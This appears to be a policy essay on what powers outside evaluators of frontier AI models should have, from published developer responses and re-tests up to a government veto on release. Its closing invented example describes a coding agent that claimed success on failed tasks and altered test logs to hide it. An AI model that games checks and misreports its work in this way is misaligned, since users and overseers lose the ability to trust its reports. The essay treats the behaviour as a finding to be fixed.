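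A public decision-maker can still favor a particular outcome. The Pentagon wants its weapons quickly, and the lead agency in an environmental review may be judging its own project, which makes it the closest of the three to an AI developer. But opponents can take a lead agency to court. Fotouhi's memo cites a 1991 case over an airport expansion, in which the judges held that a lead agency "does not have to follow EPA's comments slavishly" but does have to take them seriously. The state AI laws don't give an evaluator a similar way to challenge a developer in court.

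## Should evaluators get more power, and of what kind?

Evaluators could have much more power than METR had over gpt-oss, or Apollo Research over Claude Opus 4, and still be unable to veto a release. This table lists seven possible powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what each would show an outsider about a finding:

| Power | Is the finding public? | Did the developer answer? | Did anything change? | Did an outsider check? |
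|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published developer response | Usually, because the answer describes it | Yes | Only on the developer's word | No |
| Re-test by the original evaluator | Only if the evaluator can publish | No | Yes, for the model's behaviour | Yes |
| Publication deadline | Yes | No | No | No |
| Escalation to the board | No | Perhaps, in private | No | Only if the board orders a check |
| Escalation to government | Only if officials publish it | Perhaps, to officials | Perhaps, to officials | Only if officials test the model |
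| Required pause | No | No | No | Only if a re-test has to end the pause |
| Veto | No | No | Only that the release stopped | Only if lifting the veto requires a re-test |

The strongest powers answer the fewest of these questions. A veto can keep a dangerous model off the market, which may matter more than any document, but the public learns only that the model was not released. The return of Anthropic's two withdrawn models in July 2026 did not show what, if anything, had changed. The three weakest powers would together answer all four questions, but none would let an evaluator stop a launch.

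A published response is probably the easiest of the seven. The developer has to decide what to do about each recommendation anyway, so writing the decision down adds little work. A re-test is harder, because the evaluator needs the repaired model and enough time before launch to run the test again.

A publication deadline suits flaws that a developer can fix quickly. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI companies should adopt three practices from software security: standard flaw reports, company programmes for receiving them, and legal protection for the people who send them. The programmes would coordinate the response to flaws that affect several companies' models. An evaluator who warned only one company before publishing would leave the others exposed.

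Escalation to the board may work poorly because directors may hear the reply from the same executives whose decision the evaluator disputes. An internal audit team could help, because it works inside the company but reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model, which are expensive, slow down launches and go out of date quickly, with audits of how a company makes decisions, which are cheaper and stay valid for longer. That suggests having internal auditors check whether executives changed a procedure as promised and having the outside evaluator re-test the model.

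Escalation to government can have more force than a complaint to the board, because officials may be able to investigate or order a repair. A required pause goes further, but it needs a rule for when it ends, since a developer that could decide this for itself would only be delayed, and an evaluator that could decide it with no time limit would have a veto.

### Quarterly reports and reasons for refusing

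Charnock and colleagues wrote their recommendations for embedded assessments, but most of them would suit any evaluator with a continuing contract. They want the evaluator to publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the scope of the assessment, the findings and the evidence for them, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The list of unaddressed recommendations may be the most useful part, because any recommendation the developer ignored would appear again in each report.

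The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. That would be better than the silent exit METR offered four companies in early 2026. Charnock and colleagues still prefer a guarantee that developers can't block publication at all.

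The developer would publish a separate report saying which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and timetable, and later report its progress. The paper is inconsistent about which refusals the developer should explain. It limits this to "key" recommendations when discussing public disclosure, but its final proposals cover "any" that the developer declines. The stricter version is better. OpenAI gave public reasons for only three of the 11 gpt-oss recommendations it did not adopt, and under the looser version it could have defended that by calling the other eight minor.

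Unresolved concerns would move up through three tiers:

1. A named senior employee responsible for safety reviews every finding and is formally accountable for the company's response.
2. The board, or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, hears concerns that are serious or that the employee has not resolved.
3. A government agency hears the most serious cases if the company's own oversight has failed. The contract would specify in advance which agency, what threshold applies and what the evaluator must still redact.

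The recommended starting point includes only the first two tiers. Charnock and colleagues want the government tier to follow as embedded assessments mature, and acknowledge that it may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. They also leave open what should trigger escalation. Without a clear trigger, a developer could argue that a concern is not "serious" enough for the board. An evaluator whose contract has ended may also never find out that the developer did nothing, which is one of the better arguments for continuous assessment.

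### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that readers can't tell how much an outside assessment proves. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs and dates below are their own rough estimates from January 2026:

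| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an API, and largely the company's own statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper model access, internal records, staff interviews, and company tests the auditor repeats | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
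| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and tamper-evident logs designed to expose deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

If a developer said it had fixed a problem by retraining its model, an auditor at AAL-1 would largely accept its word. At AAL-2, the auditor could sample the training logs, repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that customers are getting the model the auditor examined. No developer currently lets outsiders make this last check.

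Under the disclosure rules, the board and relevant executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. If the company and auditor disagreed about redactions, an arbitrator or a standards body would decide. The public would get less detail than under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, in which the evaluator writes and publishes the detailed report.

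When auditors found a problem, they would recommend a remedy, and the company could fix it before the results were published. The company could also correct factual errors and object to draft conclusions, and the audit record would include its objections where appropriate. Any certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or go under review if those conditions changed materially. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavorable conclusion from the refusal.

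Letting a company fix faults before publication gives it a good reason to fix them quickly. But the public might then never learn that the faults existed or how the auditor confirmed the repairs. A published summary could solve this by listing the serious faults the company fixed during the audit, but Brundage and colleagues do not explicitly require this.

### The case for a power to stop releases

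Neither proposal includes a veto, but Anthropic wants the US government to have one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Private evaluators such as METR would not get this power.

Anthropic's plan would require independent testing for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if their developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend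 on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The main argument for giving evaluators the power to block a release is that the developer has a conflict of interest, since delaying a launch costs it money. Brundage and colleagues agree, and describe pressure on safety teams to approve models early. They propose independent auditing, which exposes a bad decision but does not prevent it. That may be enough if the developer can withdraw the model later, but not if it has published the weights.

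A law would also bind competitors. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, partly because it did not want to stop alone. Asking Congress to bind every large developer is consistent with that, but Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern because they exempt small companies. A start-up that grew past them would still face costs that Anthropic could more easily afford.

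OpenAI proposed a weaker plan in the same month. Khan (2026) analyses it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill closer to Anthropic's position. It would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) relays these terms from Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* and notes that negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. The states' record gives reason to doubt that the strictest version will pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing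 industry practice became law.

### Objections to a veto

**The tests are immature.** Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is accelerating its own development, and that even hacking and weapons tests lack agreed methods. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its plan that the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "is young". A false alarm could hold back a harmless and useful model for months. But a veto does not require a test that proves a model safe. The government could block a release only when a tester has demonstrated something specific and repeatable, such as usable help with a biological weapon, and leave vaguer worries to the weaker powers. This would miss dangers that no test can detect, as the present system does.

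**There are too few evaluators.** Charnock and colleagues warn that the few qualified organisations may have to take staff off other work to carry out embedded assessments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) describes auditors as lacking shared standards and tools. If evaluators had a veto, their backlog would delay releases. OpenAI's deadline prevents that, but as Khan observes, it makes the test only as binding as CAISI's staffing allows, so a government that wanted weak oversight could underfund the agency. A better rule might allow one extension of the deadline when testers have already reported a specific danger. Khan counts only about five frontier labs, so the workload is also smaller than it sounds.

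**Evaluators could face ruinous lawsuits.** Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, will refuse to examine the riskiest systems. A company might sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. A veto would increase the danger, since the company could also sue for the money it lost by not launching. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, limited so that the auditor, the developer or both remain liable for any harm. Giving the veto to a government would also help, because the company would then challenge the government's decision in court instead of suing a nonprofit.

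**If evaluators could block a release, the developer might stop feeling responsible for it.** UK AISI has always insisted that responsibility for a release belongs to the developer. The developer might treat an official's decision not to block a model as a guarantee that it is safe. The law could prevent this by stating that passing a test is no defence if the model causes harm. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad immunity in return for shallow audits.

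**Developers would withhold access.** Charnock and colleagues expect that developers may be less willing to volunteer for assessments if evaluators can report them to the government, and a veto would be a stronger deterrent. Compulsory testing, which Anthropic and OpenAI both propose, would solve only part of this problem, because a law can force a company to hand over a model more easily than it can make employees talk frankly. In 2025, METR's questions to Anthropic staff helped the company notice its misunderstanding about training. Staff would probably be more guarded in such conversations if METR could stop the launch.

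These replies are much more convincing for a government power to block release than for a private evaluator's veto. METR has no legal right to obtain a model and no appeals process, and it relies on the goodwill of the companies it would be blocking. A government power would be easiest to defend if it covered only demonstrated dangers, officials had to publish their reasons, and each block ended when a re-test showed the fault was gone.

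### Why a developer might act without compulsion

Developers have sometimes fixed faults quickly when nobody could force them to. During METR's three-week assessment in March 2026, Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored. METR's report describes no formal escalation procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused. But the bug was probably easy to fix, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a repair meant delaying a launch.

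Reputational pressure has the best evidence, because Microsoft, IBM and Megvii greatly improved their gender-classification products after researchers publicly named them. A confidential report to one developer does not create that pressure.

A developer may also want to avoid an expensive incident. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face break-in "temporarily slowed model development" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is good evidence that incidents are costly, but not that developers act on warnings to avoid them.

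Customers, insurers and investors could reward companies that pass audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that a business would prefer an audited model if its insurer offered better terms for using one, and they want governments to require audits before buying AI for health care or defense. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, as evidence that companies will pay for certification when buyers avoid products without it. They don't measure whether this happens in AI, and several of them work for organisations that could sell audits. They also acknowledge that customers cannot put pressure on a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling products a priority.

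Staff can press for a repair, threaten to leave or tell an evaluator what management has not heard. There is little evidence that this works. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite its own testers' doubts. Its dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 may have made other employees more cautious.

A written warning also increases a developer's legal exposure, particularly under the state laws against misleading the public. Brundage and colleagues add that courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in releasing a frontier model, so a good audit could help a company show that it was careful.

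But the same legal exposure gives a developer a reason not to ask for a report. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They warn that voluntary assessments can create legal risks for the companies that take part while shielding those that don't. This is a good argument for making outside assessment compulsory, even if assessors can't block a release. The Capital One case shows that such reports can end up in court, but it doesn't show that this prospect makes AI developers fix faults.

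### An example of a developer response

In this invented example, an evaluator called Tern tested an early snapshot of Heron 3, a coding agent from a company called Larkfield, and made three recommendations.

| Item | Larkfield's response |
|---|---|
| Dates | Finding received March 8, 2027. Response published March 22. Updated April 19, the day before release. |
| Finding | In 24 of 200 runs (12%), the agent failed a task, told the user it had succeeded, and altered the test log to match. |
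| Does Larkfield accept the finding? | Yes. Its own staff repeated the test and saw the same behaviour in 21 of 200 runs. |
| Recommendation 1: retrain the model | **Accepted.** Owner: Ana Ruiz, head of model training. Completed April 2. Larkfield removed training tasks that had rewarded the agent for claiming success. |
| Recommendation 2: stop the agent from editing test logs | **Accepted.** Owner: Tom Adeyemi, head of product security. Completed March 29. |
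| Recommendation 3: delay release until false claims of success fall below 1% | **Rejected.** Owner: Mei Lin, chief executive. Reason: users can now compare the agent's claim with a log it cannot alter, so Larkfield considers the remaining risk acceptable. The board's safety committee received Tern's objection on April 12. |
| Re-test by Tern, April 5–9, on the release version | Original tasks: false claims in 3 of 200 runs (1.5%). New tasks: 9 of 200 (4.5%), compared with 22 of 200 (11%) for the early snapshot. The agent altered no logs. |
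| Tern's comment, printed unedited | "We confirm these results. We still advise delay, because many users will not read the log." |
| What would change the decision | False claims above 5% in monthly checks of real use. Larkfield would then withdraw the agent until Tern had tested a new version. |
| Next update | July 19, 2027, including the monthly figures. |

Retraining cut the model's false claims by almost 90% on the original tasks, but by closer to 60% on tasks it had not seen before. Larkfield could have reported only the first figure without saying anything false. Readers can see the difference because Tern re-tested both versions on new tasks and Larkfield published the result. They can also see who at Larkfield decided to release the agent against Tern's advice, and why.
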